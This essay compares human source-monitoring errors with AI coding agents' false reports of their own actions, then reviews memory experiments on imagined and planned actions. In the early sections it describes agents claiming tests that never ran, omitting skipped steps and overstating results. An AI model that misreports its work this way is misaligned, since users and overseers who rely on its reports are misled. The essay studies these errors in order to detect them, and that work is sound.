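# Human source monitoring and reconstructive memory as a guide to errors in AI agents' reports of their own actions

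## Agents' reports and human memory: the background

People sometimes remember doing things they only planned, imagined or watched someone else do, and they fill gaps in their memories with what usually happens. Psychologists study these errors mainly through two concepts. Source monitoring is judging where a remembered item came from, and reconstructive memory is the idea that remembering rebuilds an event from fragments and general knowledge. AI agents make errors that look similar. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools in a loop and then tells the user what it did. Its report sometimes lists tests that never ran or files it never opened.

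These reports matter because they are often all that anyone reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a programming task and come back to a report, and agents that resume earlier work in a new session and rely on records of what was done. If a report contains a false statement, later work can be based on it.

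### The parts of an agent session

A language model on its own produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes how a model does these things through other software. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns a tool result to the conversation. If the model describes sending an email but makes no tool call, no email is sent.

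Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. Given this prompt, the model produces either a tool call or a closing message to the user. If it produces a tool call, the software executes it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a closing message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message is the final report. The full record of messages, calls and results is the transcript.

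Many agents also write a plan before they start or as they work, either in ordinary prose or with a special tool such as Codex's built-in update_plan. Plan tools slightly blur the distinction between planning an action and taking it, because a call to one is a real entry in the transcript but only records an intention. For example, an agent can make a tool call that adds "run the tests" to its task list without having run any tests.

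Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, divide an agent's session into three records: the stated plan, the log of executed calls and the final report. The model writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software writes the log as the calls happen. A reader can therefore check both of the model's accounts against a record that the model did not write. The report is also much shorter than the log. In the programming sessions they studied, the median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

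Checking a report against a log still takes some judgment, because a command can do more than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues reviewed a report that an installation command had created a certain file. Although nobody had looked at the file afterwards, they accepted the claim because the file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and creating that file is a normal side effect of the command.

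### One skipped step

An invented session helps distinguish several kinds of error. A user asks an agent to raise a time limit in a web service's settings and publish the change. The agent writes a plan with five steps: read the configuration file, edit it, run the tests, commit the change (save it as a new version in the project's history) and push it (send that version to the shared server). The agent carries out four of the steps, but its final report lists all five.

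| Step | Stated plan | Transcript | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | planned | call and result | "read" |
| Edit it | planned | call and result | "edited" |
| Run the tests | planned | no call | "ran the tests" |
| Commit | planned | call and result | "committed" |
| Push | planned | call and result | "pushed" |

The third line of the report is a false claim of action, meaning it states that the agent carried out a step when the transcript shows that it did not. A final report that makes such a claim is an overclaim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test around this notion in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their definition is useful because it does not require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of the delivered work. The claim to have run the tests is false even if the tests would have passed. Kraishan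 and Jitkajornwanich quote a similar claim from a real session, in which the agent reported "All tests pass" although every command had only searched the text of the test files.

Suppose instead that the report had listed the four completed steps and left the tests out. This would be an omission: nothing in the report would be untrue, but a user who had seen the plan might assume that the tests had run. Smyth and colleagues count omissions and overclaims separately, but group both as "misleading", in contrast to admissions, in which the agent discloses the gap. (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use "omission" for the share of completed actions that a report never mentions. Most of that is ordinary brevity, because a report makes a handful of claims about dozens of actions.) In research on human memory, Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives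 on False Memory and Deception*, similarly distinguish errors of omission, which people usually attribute to forgetting, from errors of commission, in which people remember an event in distorted form or remember one that never happened. The false claim about the tests belongs with the errors of commission.

An agent's work can also fail even though its report is true. Suppose the agent ran the tests and they passed, as it reported, but the new time limit still broke the service the next morning. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether programming agents can build other agents, counts a report as unsupported only if the session's own records contradict it. A later failure on unseen test cases does not by itself count against what the agent wrote about its earlier testing. An agent can also do the work correctly and then misreport it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that correctly created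 four new to-do files but then reported fourteen pending items when the directory held ten.

Many errors fall between a false claim of action and a wrong result. In these cases the agent did something real but overstated it in the report. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line that gave the number of files checked, and announced "All clean". The agent had run the check, but the line it kept did not establish that the code was clean. Such cases far outnumber invented actions in their collection of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then conceded were wrong, only 13 of which misstated what the agent had done or when. The error that most resembles a person mistaking a plan for a completed action is therefore a small share of the errors in agents' reports, at least among those that users catch.

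A liar asserts something they know to be untrue and wants the listener to believe it. The table above cannot show whether the agent lied, since a lie and an honest mistake would produce the same sentence beside the same missing call. Having the whole transcript in its prompt does not prove that the agent "knew" its claim was false, because the evidence could have been available without influencing the sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that their comparison of plans, logs and reports does not reveal intent. "False claim of action" is a useful term because it describes the statement and leaves its cause open.

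### Four terms from the study of memory

A woman on her way to the station stops and wonders: did I lock the door, or did I only think of it?

She is engaged in source monitoring. Johnson and Mitchell, in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, define this as the cognitive processes by which people attribute mental experiences to their origins. One of their examples is deciding whether one took one's medication or just thought about taking it. The task is hard, on their account, because a memory carries no tag naming its source, so people have to infer the source from what the memory is like. If the woman wrongly decides that she locked the door, she commits a source misattribution, mistaking her memory of thinking about locking it for a memory of doing so.

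Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what people perceived or did from what they thought or imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea in 1981, and it became part of the broader source monitoring framework in the early 1990s. Arnould's *reality monitoring* uses the definition from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's 1993 review, which contrasts "internally generated" with "externally derived" information. A standard example is trying to remember whether you locked the door or only thought about locking it. In *Did I turn off the gas?*, Brandt, Bergström and colleagues (2014) used brain scanning to study this kind of memory. Participants performed some everyday actions with real objects, imagined performing others, and later tried to recall which was which.

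On the reconstructive view of memory, people rebuild an event when they recall it, rather than replaying a stored recording. They draw partly on what they retained and partly on what they know about events of that kind. Toglia and colleagues credit the strongest version to the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who argued that all remembering, even when accurate, depends on reconstruction. The woman locks her door every weekday, so her general knowledge of how she leaves the house includes a locking step. Such knowledge is called a schema, or more exactly a script, since it concerns a sequence of actions. It can add the locking step to her memory of a morning when she never thought of locking the door.

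She can therefore form the same false belief either by mistaking a thought for an action or by filling a gap in her memory with what she usually does. The invented agent session has the same ambiguity, because running the tests was part of the agent's plan and is also what programmers normally do before they commit a change. The false line could come from either source, if it comes from either at all. Telling them apart would require sessions in which the plan and the usual routine differ.

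Confabulation, the last of the four terms, was first used in clinical settings. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines it as the production of false memories without intention to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives the example of Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When asked how he had four children, he said they were adopted, and he was sincere in both answers. Bortolotti also applies the term to healthy people who give poorly grounded explanations of their own choices and believe them. She considers people who report what they know to be untrue to be lying rather than confabulating.

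Philosophers dispute the clinical definition. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* points out that a confabulation may be partly true, or wholly true by accident, while a genuine memory may be partly false, so falsehood cannot distinguish them. It looks for the difference in how the memory came about. For most purposes it is enough to define confabulation as a false account given without intent to deceive, but the philosophical point also applies well to agents. If an agent wrote "ran the tests" at the end of every programming job, whatever happened, the statement would be true whenever it had run them. It would be no better founded then than on the other jobs, but a count of false claims would miss it.

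There is also reason to be cautious about applying the word "confabulation" to agents at all. Calling an agent's false report a confabulation assumes that the agent had nothing like an intent to deceive, which is part of what we want to find out.

### How much the comparison claims

Psychologists know a fair amount about when people confuse what they planned to do with what they did. Whether those conditions also predict when AI agents will do so depends on how strong a comparison one draws between agents and people. There are three versions of the comparison, each stronger than the one before.

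The weakest claim is that the errors look alike. A person remembers locking a door that she only thought of locking, and an agent reports tests that it only planned to run. A few well-chosen pairs of examples are enough to establish this, and the sessions quoted above nearly do so. But we can't predict anything from such a likeness, and it is easy to find because different causes can produce the same false report. A contractor who bills for an inspection he knows he skipped leaves the same paperwork as one who misremembers doing it. For agents, the obvious rival explanation is that training has rewarded reports that look like success.

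A stronger claim is that the same conditions increase errors in both people and agents. For example, if people confuse plans with deeds more often after a delay, then agents should do so more often when a long stretch of work separates the plan from the report. One can test this by changing one condition and holding the rest constant. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) ran a similar test on six language models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Each model saw pairs of words in which the second word was either supplied or left for the model to invent, and then had to identify which words were its own. The models identified their own words without error when asked immediately, but when asked after a whole block of pairs, they did worse on their own words than on the supplied ones. The experiment used words rather than actions, so it bears only indirectly on agents' reports,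 but its design suits the claim. Evidence of this sort would help people decide which reports to check, whatever caused the pattern.

The strongest claim is that the same mechanism produces the errors in people and in agents. Showing that the errors occur under the same conditions in both would not prove this. Long sessions, for example, might increase false claims simply because they leave more steps undone, which gives an agent trained to look successful more to cover up. In Johnson and Mitchell's framework, accurate and inaccurate source judgments arise in the same way, so a shared mechanism would also have to explain the agent's true reports.

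It would also have to account for the fact that transcripts label the source of each item, while human memories carry no such tag. In the Codex records that Bolin prints, every item is marked by type, such as a tool call, a tool's output or a message to the user, and each output carries the identifying number of the call that produced it. The model receives this record again every time the software queries it, whereas the woman on her way to the station cannot go back over her morning. Whether the tags have much effect on the wording of a final report is an open question, and the contrast with people also weakens as sessions grow. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the record with a shorter list of items, and from then on the agent, like a person, works from a reduced version of what happened.

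## How people judge whether they did something or only thought of it

The woman on her way to the station has no record of her morning to look up, yet people in her position usually get the answer right. By the 1970s psychologists knew that people add general knowledge to their memories. Marcia Johnson recalled in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that this left her wondering why, if people construct what they remember, they don't make everything up. She and Raye proposed their 1981 model of reality monitoring to answer that question.

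### Inferring a source from the features of a memory

Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, describe Johnson and Raye's model, in which people infer a memory's source from its features. These features are sensory qualities such as colour and sound, the context of time and place, the meaning of the event, and traces of the "cognitive operations" that produced the memory, roughly the mental effort of thinking it up. Perceived events tend to leave more sensory and contextual detail, while imagined events tend to leave more traces of effort.

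If the woman locked her door, she may remember the key sticking, the sound of the bolt and a neighbour passing on the stairs. If she only thought of it, she may remember telling herself to lock up while she looked for her shoes.

These differences hold only on average. Johnson and Mitchell note in *Source Monitoring* that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so no amount of detail can establish a memory's source with certainty. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, describe the judgment as a weighted combination of the features or as a comparison with earlier memories of a similar kind. Either way, people will misjudge a memory's source when it resembles a typical memory from another source.

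The source monitoring framework of 1993 applies the same reasoning to any pair of sources. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude it came from radio rather than television.

People usually make these judgments quickly and without deliberation. Johnson and Mitchell contrast this with a slower check, in which a person looks for more information and reasons about whether the memory can be right. For example, someone might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town at the time. People are more likely to make this slower check when a mistake would be serious. Physical evidence, such as the train ticket in Garrison and colleagues' example, might also make a person more confident that a remembered event took place.

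The slower check, though, is often a judgment of plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who decide that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Inferences like this work well but mislead people when events depart from the usual pattern. The woman locks her door every weekday, so if she reasons carefully, she will probably conclude that she locked it this time, whether she did or not.

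Johnson and Mitchell list several other conditions that increase errors. People do worse when they divide their attention during the event or while judging it later, when they have little time to decide, when they accept weak evidence, and when the possible sources resemble each other.

### Why easy, vivid and habitual thoughts pass as deeds

On this account, people are most likely to mistake a thought for something they did when their memory of it has a lot of sensory detail or few traces of mental effort.

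Several kinds of experiment provide evidence on sensory detail. Finke and colleagues describe one in which people both saw and imagined the same pictures, and those with vivid imagery were especially likely to overestimate how often they had seen them. In another, people imagined some words and heard a second person say others. They confused the two more often if they had imagined the words in that person's voice rather than their own.

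Garrison and colleagues tested 45 adults with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants read some pairs and heard others, and supplied the second word when it was missing. They either said each completed pair aloud or only thought it. Afterwards they judged the source of the words less accurately for pairs they had heard than for pairs they had read. The experimenters had predicted this because inner speech resembles spoken words more than printed ones. Participants were also more accurate for pairs they had said aloud than for pairs they had only thought.

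They also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember having produced something themselves, so they attribute a memory without traces of effort to the outside world. This does not apply directly to the locked door, because locking it and thinking of locking it would both be the woman's own doing. She needs evidence of the movement and its effects. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* argues that people remember actions in the same way as other events, by features such as the path of a movement and what they felt, saw and heard while making it.

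Finke and colleagues tested the role of effort with simple symmetrical figures cut in half. In a first experiment, 24 students imagined the missing halves and rated the difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Figures whose left and right sides matched were easier to complete (average rating 1.86) than figures whose top and bottom matched (2.50). Another 96 students then saw a mixture of whole figures and halves, and 48 of them were told to imagine the missing halves. Afterwards, all 96 looked at whole figures and said whether each had appeared before as a whole, as a half, or not at all.

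Imagining the missing half made it harder for students to remember which figures had been halves, but only with the easy, left-right figures. Finke and colleagues suggest that completing the harder figures left a memory of the effort, and that this reminded students that they had supplied half of the figure themselves.

Two other findings they report support the same conclusion. People have more trouble identifying the source of dreams they really had than of dreams they deliberately made up. And in one study people distinguished seen from imagined drawings of common objects with about 95% accuracy, while in another their accuracy was only 56% for letters of the alphabet, which are very easy to picture. The two studies differed in many other ways, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

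None of these experiments used habitual actions, but the theory gives a clear reason to expect people to confuse thinking of such actions with doing them. Thinking of something one does every day takes almost no effort, so the memory contains little to mark it as a thought. Memories of earlier occasions can also add realistic detail, since the woman knows exactly how her key feels in the lock. As we saw, checking whether the memory is plausible won't help her.

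### The signal-strength account

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) propose a simpler rule in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. On their account, people take a sensory experience to be real if it is strong enough to cross a "reality threshold". Mental images rarely cross it because they are usually weaker than perceptions.

In their first experiment, 272 people looked at flickering visual noise on a screen, imagined a pattern of tilted stripes in it, and rated how vivid the image was. On the last of ten trials, the experimenters faded in a faint pattern of real stripes without warning, either matching the imagined tilt or at right angles to it. The participants then said whether there had really been stripes on the screen. The experimenters asked each person only once, because people who know that something real might appear start looking for it.

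Dijkstra and Fleming used the design to compare three hypotheses. Let *X* be the strength of the input from the screen, *V* the strength of the mental image, α a weight on the input, and *P* the strength of what the person seems to see. Under each hypothesis, the person answers "real" if *P* exceeds the threshold.

| Hypothesis | Formula | Effect of imagining the same stripes as those on the screen |
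|---|---|---|
| Imagery and perception stay separate | *P* = *X* | No change in "real" answers |
| People discount what they meant to imagine | *P* = α*X* − *V* | Fewer "real" answers |
| Imagery and perception add together | *P* = *V* + α*X* | More "real" answers |

The second hypothesis goes back to an experiment that Mary Cheves West Perky published in 1910. She asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it, and they all mistook the pictures for images they had imagined.

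Dijkstra and Fleming found the opposite effect. Of the people whose imagined stripes matched the real ones, 41% said the stripes were real, compared with 25% of those whose stripes did not match. In the matching condition, people who answered "real" had rated their mental image as more vivid than those who did not (3.12 against 2.16 on a five-point scale). The third hypothesis predicts both results. It also fits a second experiment, in which 339 people were shown no stripes at all. Those who wrongly reported real stripes rated their mental image as more vivid than those who correctly said they had imagined them. A later brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, links such judgments to the combined strength of imagined and perceived signals in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain.

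The signal-strength account and Johnson and Raye's model both predict that vivid images are the most likely to be mistaken for real ones. But in Johnson and Raye's model, traces of the deliberate effort to produce an image help people recognise it as imaginary, however vivid it is, whereas on the signal-strength account a strong enough image seems real even to someone producing it on purpose. Trying to imagine stripes did not lead Dijkstra and Fleming's participants to discount the stripes they saw.

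However, the experiment tested judgments about faint stripes made moments later, while the woman wondering about the locked door is judging a memory of an action, and traces of effort might be more useful to her than they were to the participants. There are also objections to relying on strength alone. *Imagery*, a 2026 article, points out that people can vividly imagine objects that could not exist, and that they can often summon and move an image at will, which they cannot do with reality.

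Dijkstra and Fleming have moved towards a mixed view. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that people need to tell imagination from perception because the brain uses its perceptual systems for both. Someone wondering whether a couch will fit through a door can draw on what they have learned from seeing and moving real objects, but the resulting brain activity resembles perception. Detail cannot always separate the two, because people sometimes imagine in detail. A sense of control can't either, since images sometimes come to mind unbidden and people also direct their attention when they perceive. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that people must weigh several cues flexibly, which is close to what Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981.

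The threshold for judging an experience real may also vary. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants rarely saw projected images in daily life, so they had little reason to suspect one. If so, two people could have equally strong experiences and still give different answers because one is readier to say "real". Likewise, a person may claim to have done something because she remembers doing it or because she tends to assume that she did.

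### Separating source memory from guessing

Simple scores do not distinguish these two possibilities. A common measure is the share of recognised items that a person attributes to the right source. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* explains that this share reflects both source memory and guessing, because some right answers are lucky guesses.

In 1996 Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a model that separates them, the two-high-threshold multinomial model of source monitoring. "Multinomial" means that the model gives a probability for each of several possible answers. The "two thresholds" concern recognition: a person may recognise an old item as old, and may also recognise a new item as new. Suppose that people have planned some actions, performed others, and must later say whether each action on a list was "performed", "only planned" or "new". The model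 then has five parameters, each of them a probability:

- *D*: recognising an item from earlier, or recognising that a new item is new
- *d*: recalling the source of an item one has recognised
- *a*: guessing "performed" for a recognised item whose source one can't recall
- *b*: guessing that an item is old when one has not recognised it as either old or new
- *g*: guessing "performed" for an item one has only guessed to be old

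The notation varies slightly between studies. *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* uses these five letters, while *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* (Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version of the model, in which a single *g* covers both kinds of source guess.

"Guessing" here means giving any answer that does not rest on remembering the source, whether it is picked at random or sensibly inferred from what people expect to happen. Such expectations seem to affect people's guesses rather than their source memory, according to *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*.

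Take an action that someone planned but never performed. There are two ways for them to claim that they performed it. They may recognise the action, fail to recall its source, and guess "performed". Or they may fail to recognise it, guess that it is old, and then guess "performed". Adding the two gives the probability of a false claim:

P("performed" | only planned) = *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

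For an action that they did perform, both routes lead to the right answer by luck, and there is a third route, which is to recognise the action and recall its source:

P("performed" | performed) = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

Suppose that *D* is 0.9, *d* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3, and both *a* and *g* are 0.8. Out of 100 actions that a person only planned, she recognises 90. She recalls that 54 of these were only plans and guesses about the other 36, calling about 29 of them "performed". Of the ten actions that she does not recognise, she guesses that three are old and calls two or three of those "performed". In total, she falsely claims to have performed about 31 of the 100 actions.

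Now suppose her source memory gets worse and *d* falls to 0.2, with everything else unchanged. Her false claims almost double, to 60 in 100, but her correct claims about actions she did perform fall only from 85 in 100 to 78.

| Source memory (*d*) | Guessing "performed" (*a* = *g*) | False claims about planned actions | Correct claims about performed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.312 | 0.852 |
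| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.780 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.735 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.555 |

These parameter values are invented for illustration. A guessing rate of 0.8 would be high for a laboratory study. Sarafoglou and colleagues expect a value near 0.5 when both sources are equally common and the experimenter assigns items to them at random. That rate would be less surprising in ordinary life, because people tend to match their guesses to how often each source has occurred. Someone who did this and carried out four in five of her plans would guess "performed" 80% of the time.

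The effect is uneven because a person who usually guesses "performed" will usually be right about the things she performed, whether or not she remembers them. When *d* falls by a given amount, false claims rise in proportion to *a* and correct claims fall in proportion to 1 − *a*. With *a* at 0.8, the rise is four times as large as the fall. With no source memory, she would still be right about 74% of the actions she performed, but she would also falsely claim to have performed 74% of those she only planned.

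So anyone who checks a person's memory only against things she really did will mostly miss the fault. The same is true of checking reports, whatever causes their errors. In the invented agent session, a reviewer who looked up only the four steps the agent carried out would have found nothing wrong.

If *d* stays at 0.6 but the person guesses "performed" only half the time, her false claims drop from 0.312 to 0.195, although she remembers no more than before. Her correct claims also drop, from 0.852 to 0.735, because she makes fewer lucky guesses.

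So one cannot judge how good someone's source memory is from their rate of false claims alone. A person with a *d* of 0.34 who guesses evenly would make false claims 31% of the time, the same rate as the person in the first row of the table. Telling them apart also requires their rates of correct claims, which would be 62% for the person with a *d* of 0.34 and 85% for the person in the first row. Subtracting the rate of false claims from the rate of correct claims removes the guesses and leaves *D* × *d*, which is 0.54 in both rows of the table where *d* is 0.6.

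Including new items in the test makes it possible to estimate *D*. In the example, the person would call 93% of the old actions and 3% of the new ones old. The difference, 0.90, is *D*, and dividing 0.54 by 0.90 gives the *d* of 0.6. A full test therefore needs actions that people performed, actions that they only planned, and actions that they neither planned nor performed. The model also predicts that people will rarely claim to have performed actions of this last kind (about 2% of the time in the example), as long as they are good at recognising what is new.

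### What the model leaves open

The model simplifies source memory by treating it as all or nothing, although people often recall only part of a source. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* uses a variant that allows for partial recall. The model also treats "planned" and "performed" as alternatives, even though people plan most actions before they perform them.

Other psychologists prefer signal-detection models, in which the evidence for a source varies continuously. That seems closer to Johnson's framework, in which people weigh features that come in degrees. The choice of model may not matter much for separating memory from bias. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* fitted a model of each type to five experiments and found that both captured changes in bias in their bias parameters.

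People may mistake easily imagined things for real ones because their source memory for them is poor or because they guess differently about them. Krefeld-Schwalb, Ellis and Oswald (2015), in *Source Memory for Mental Imagery*, repeated the experiment with half figures, using silhouettes of birds, butterflies, leaves and insects, and analysed the answers of 234 students with a closely related model. They again found more confusion for pictures that were easy to complete in imagination. Ease seemed to affect the students' guesses, and there was no clear sign that it weakened their source memory. Students were more inclined to guess that an easy picture had appeared before, and those who had used their imagination were also more inclined to guess that it had appeared whole.

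Finke and colleagues attributed the confusion to a missing trace of effort in the memory. The newer result suggests that much of the confusion arises later, when a person who has forgotten the source sees the picture again, finds it easy to imagine whole, and takes this as a sign that she saw it whole. I would not rule out the older explanation, because only one of the four conditions gave reasonable evidence that ease has no effect on source memory for the halved pictures, and some of the estimates were very uncertain. In one condition, for example, the estimate of *d* for those pictures was 0.11, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.53.

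## Experiments on planned, imagined, watched and performed actions

Most of the experiments described so far used pictures or words. To study mistakes like the one the woman fears about her door, psychologists have had people perform some actions and only plan, imagine or watch other actions. Later they have asked the people which actions they performed.

### Plans and performed tasks

In an experiment reported in R. E. Anderson's 1984 paper "Did I do it or did I only imagine doing it?", people traced some patterns, imagined tracing others, and only looked at the rest. They confused imagined tracing with real tracing more easily than they confused looking with real tracing. Imagining the movement therefore added to the confusion, beyond any effect of seeing the pattern.

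Planning an action differs slightly from imagining it, because the planner intends to carry it out. Kausler, Lichty and Freund (1985), in *Adult age differences in recognition memory and frequency judgments*, compared planned and performed actions. Their participants, 24 adults aged 18 to 27 and 24 aged 62 to 80, planned tasks such as card sorting and arithmetic and then performed them, some more often than others. Afterwards they estimated how often they had planned and how often they had performed each task. The older group was worse at identifying the tasks it had performed, but as good as the younger group at telling planning from performing. Trying to memorise the tasks made no difference in either group.

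This comparison shows that the ability held up with age, but not how often either group mistook a planned action for a performed one. The participants judged frequencies, and someone who thinks she sorted cards three times when she did so twice does not necessarily believe she did a task she never did.

Later experimenters mostly asked people to imagine actions, which may make errors more or less likely than planning does. Having planned an action gives people a reason to guess later that they performed it, but being told to imagine kissing a plastic frog does not. On the other hand, *Telling the Same Story Twice* (Koriat, Ben-Zur and Sheffer, 1988) describes the psychologist Kurt Lewin's idea that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the task is complete. If so, people might remember an unfinished plan as something they still have to do. The rates that follow are therefore only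 a rough guide to how often people mistake planned actions for performed ones.

### Imagining an action repeatedly

Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, used a three-session design that other researchers have since adopted. In the first session, people heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They performed some of the actions, imagined performing others, and only heard the rest. In the second, held between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing various actions, some of them new, one, three or five times. In the third, they had to say which actions were from the first session and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one then.

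The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they claimed to have performed it in the first. This effect, called imagination inflation, occurred both for actions they had only heard about in the first session and for actions that had not come up in that session.

Thomas and Bulevich (2006), in *Effective Cue Utilization Reduces Memory Errors in Older Adults*, used the same design with 54 younger adults (average age 23) and 54 older adults (average age 75). In the first session, each person performed 15 actions and imagined 15 others, spending 15 seconds on each. All the actions were odd, so that nobody would happen to perform them at home between sessions. The next day, participants imagined some of these actions and some new ones, once or five times, with the necessary objects in front of them. They took the memory test two days or two weeks later.

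The table gives the percentage of actions people said they had performed in the first session. The three figures in each cell are for actions they had imagined zero, one and five times in the second session.

| Group and delay | Not in the first session | Imagined in the first session | Performed in the first session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, 2 days | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 94, 98, 97 |
| Younger, 2 weeks | 3, 10, 20 | 4, 11, 23 | 68, 87, 89 |
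| Older, 2 days | 1, 8, 17 | 4, 16, 27 | 92, 96, 98 |
| Older, 2 weeks | 4, 17, 41 | 14, 39, 46 | 48, 76, 89 |

Younger adults made almost no false claims after two days, however often they had imagined an action. After two weeks they falsely claimed about a fifth of the actions that they had imagined five times in the second session. Older adults made more errors at both delays. (Thomas and Bulevich also cite Kausler and colleagues for an age difference in telling plans from deeds, although Kausler and colleagues reported none.)

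Repeated imagining also increased correct claims. Two weeks after the second session, younger adults correctly claimed 68% of the performed actions they had not imagined since, and 89% of those they had imagined five times. Subtracting false claims about imagined actions from correct claims about performed ones, as in the guessing model described earlier, gives 64 percentage points without further imagining and 66 points after five imaginings. Among older adults, the difference rose from 34 points to 43.

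On that model, imagining would have made people more willing to say "I did it" without weakening their memory for the source. The model does not fit these data perfectly, because it assumes that people recognise performed and imagined actions equally well, and they recognised performed ones better. Alternatively, imagining an action may have revived true memories of performing it while also producing false ones. Under either explanation, looking only at the false claims overstates the harm that repeated imagining does to memory.

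Imagining an action can lead people to believe they performed it, even when the action is odd. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her work on false memories, described a test of this in a keynote address reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Grand Illusions Of Memory*. The test involved 210 participants and included both ordinary actions, such as flipping a coin, and odd ones, such as kissing a plastic frog. About 15% of the time, participants later said they had done things they had only imagined. Repeated imagining increased false claims about both kinds of action.

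The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, and without imagining the same thing five times. *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* describes an experiment in which people walked around a campus. Along the way, some performed actions or imagined performing them, while others watched the experimenter perform them or imagined the experimenter doing so. They took a second walk the next day and a memory test two weeks later. Imagining an action just once led some people to falsely remember that it had been performed, whether the action was familiar or bizarre.

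### Mistaking a thought for a deed, and a deed for a thought

People can also make the opposite error and think they only imagined something they did. Bücken, Otgaar and colleagues (2022), in *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, compared the two errors in a session of about half an hour with 30 students. The students watched the experimenter perform 24 simple actions, such as waving a hand. They performed eight of these themselves, imagined performing another eight, and neither performed nor imagined the rest. They then sorted cards naming the actions into three piles, and correctly placed 95% of the performed actions, 75% of the imagined ones and 78% of the rest.

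Next, the students made a statement about each of the 16 actions they had performed or imagined, and repeated it convincingly ten times. Most of the statements were true, but each student also had to deny one action they had performed and claim to have performed one they had only imagined.

When the students sorted the cards again, 16 of the 30 (53%) moved the falsely admitted action from "imagined" to "performed". None moved the falsely denied action from "performed" to "imagined", but one student moved it to the pile for actions they had done nothing about.

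Bücken and colleagues point out that the students had imagined every action they falsely admitted to, and imagining an action can create a false memory by itself. To separate the effect of falsely admitting from the effect of imagining, some students would also have had to falsely admit to actions they had neither performed nor imagined.

Average accuracy for imagined actions fell from 75% to 67% between the two sortings. Nearly all of that fall came from students who moved the falsely admitted action out of the "imagined" pile. So students did not, on balance, get worse at placing actions they had imagined and then truthfully denied. This partial check suggests that repeating the false claim mattered, perhaps because the students pictured the action again each time they said they had done it.

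Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, found no such asymmetry between performing and watching. They studied observation inflation, in which people remember an action as their own after watching someone else do it. In earlier studies, people had performed some actions and read about others in one phase, watched someone perform actions in a second phase, and then answered questions about the first phase only. "Watched" was not a possible answer, so someone who clearly remembered watching an action, but had forgotten which phase it was in, had to pick the nearest available answer, which might be "performed".

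Neszmélyi and Pfister had participants do three tasks in a single phase. Participants used a mouse to drag pictures of eight objects into a box, commanded a simulated robot named SAM to drag eight others, and read instructions about another eight without doing anything. A day later, 65 people labelled these instructions and some new ones as "performed", "commanded", "read" or "new".

Participants labelled 26.15% of SAM's actions as their own and attributed 25.96% of their own actions to SAM. They confused performing with reading less often, but again about equally in both directions, labelling 21% of the read instructions "performed" and 18% of their own actions "read". They said they had performed only 2% of the new actions.

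This result bears on the motor simulation account, an influential explanation of observation inflation. It holds that watching a movement activates the same programmes in the brain as making it, and that people later mistake the traces for evidence that they acted. Neszmélyi and Pfister accept that such traces may matter. But since both watching and performing produce them, the traces may help people tell actions from things they only read about without making them more likely to answer "I did it" than "SAM did it". The result makes it unlikely that adults have a general tendency to take credit for what others did.

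The two experiments may disagree because people remembered their own actions much better in one than in the other. Bücken and colleagues' students were tested only minutes after making a variety of body movements, and they made few errors about the actions they had performed. Neszmélyi and Pfister's participants had repeatedly made the same mouse movement, and a day later they correctly labelled only 51% of the actions they had performed.

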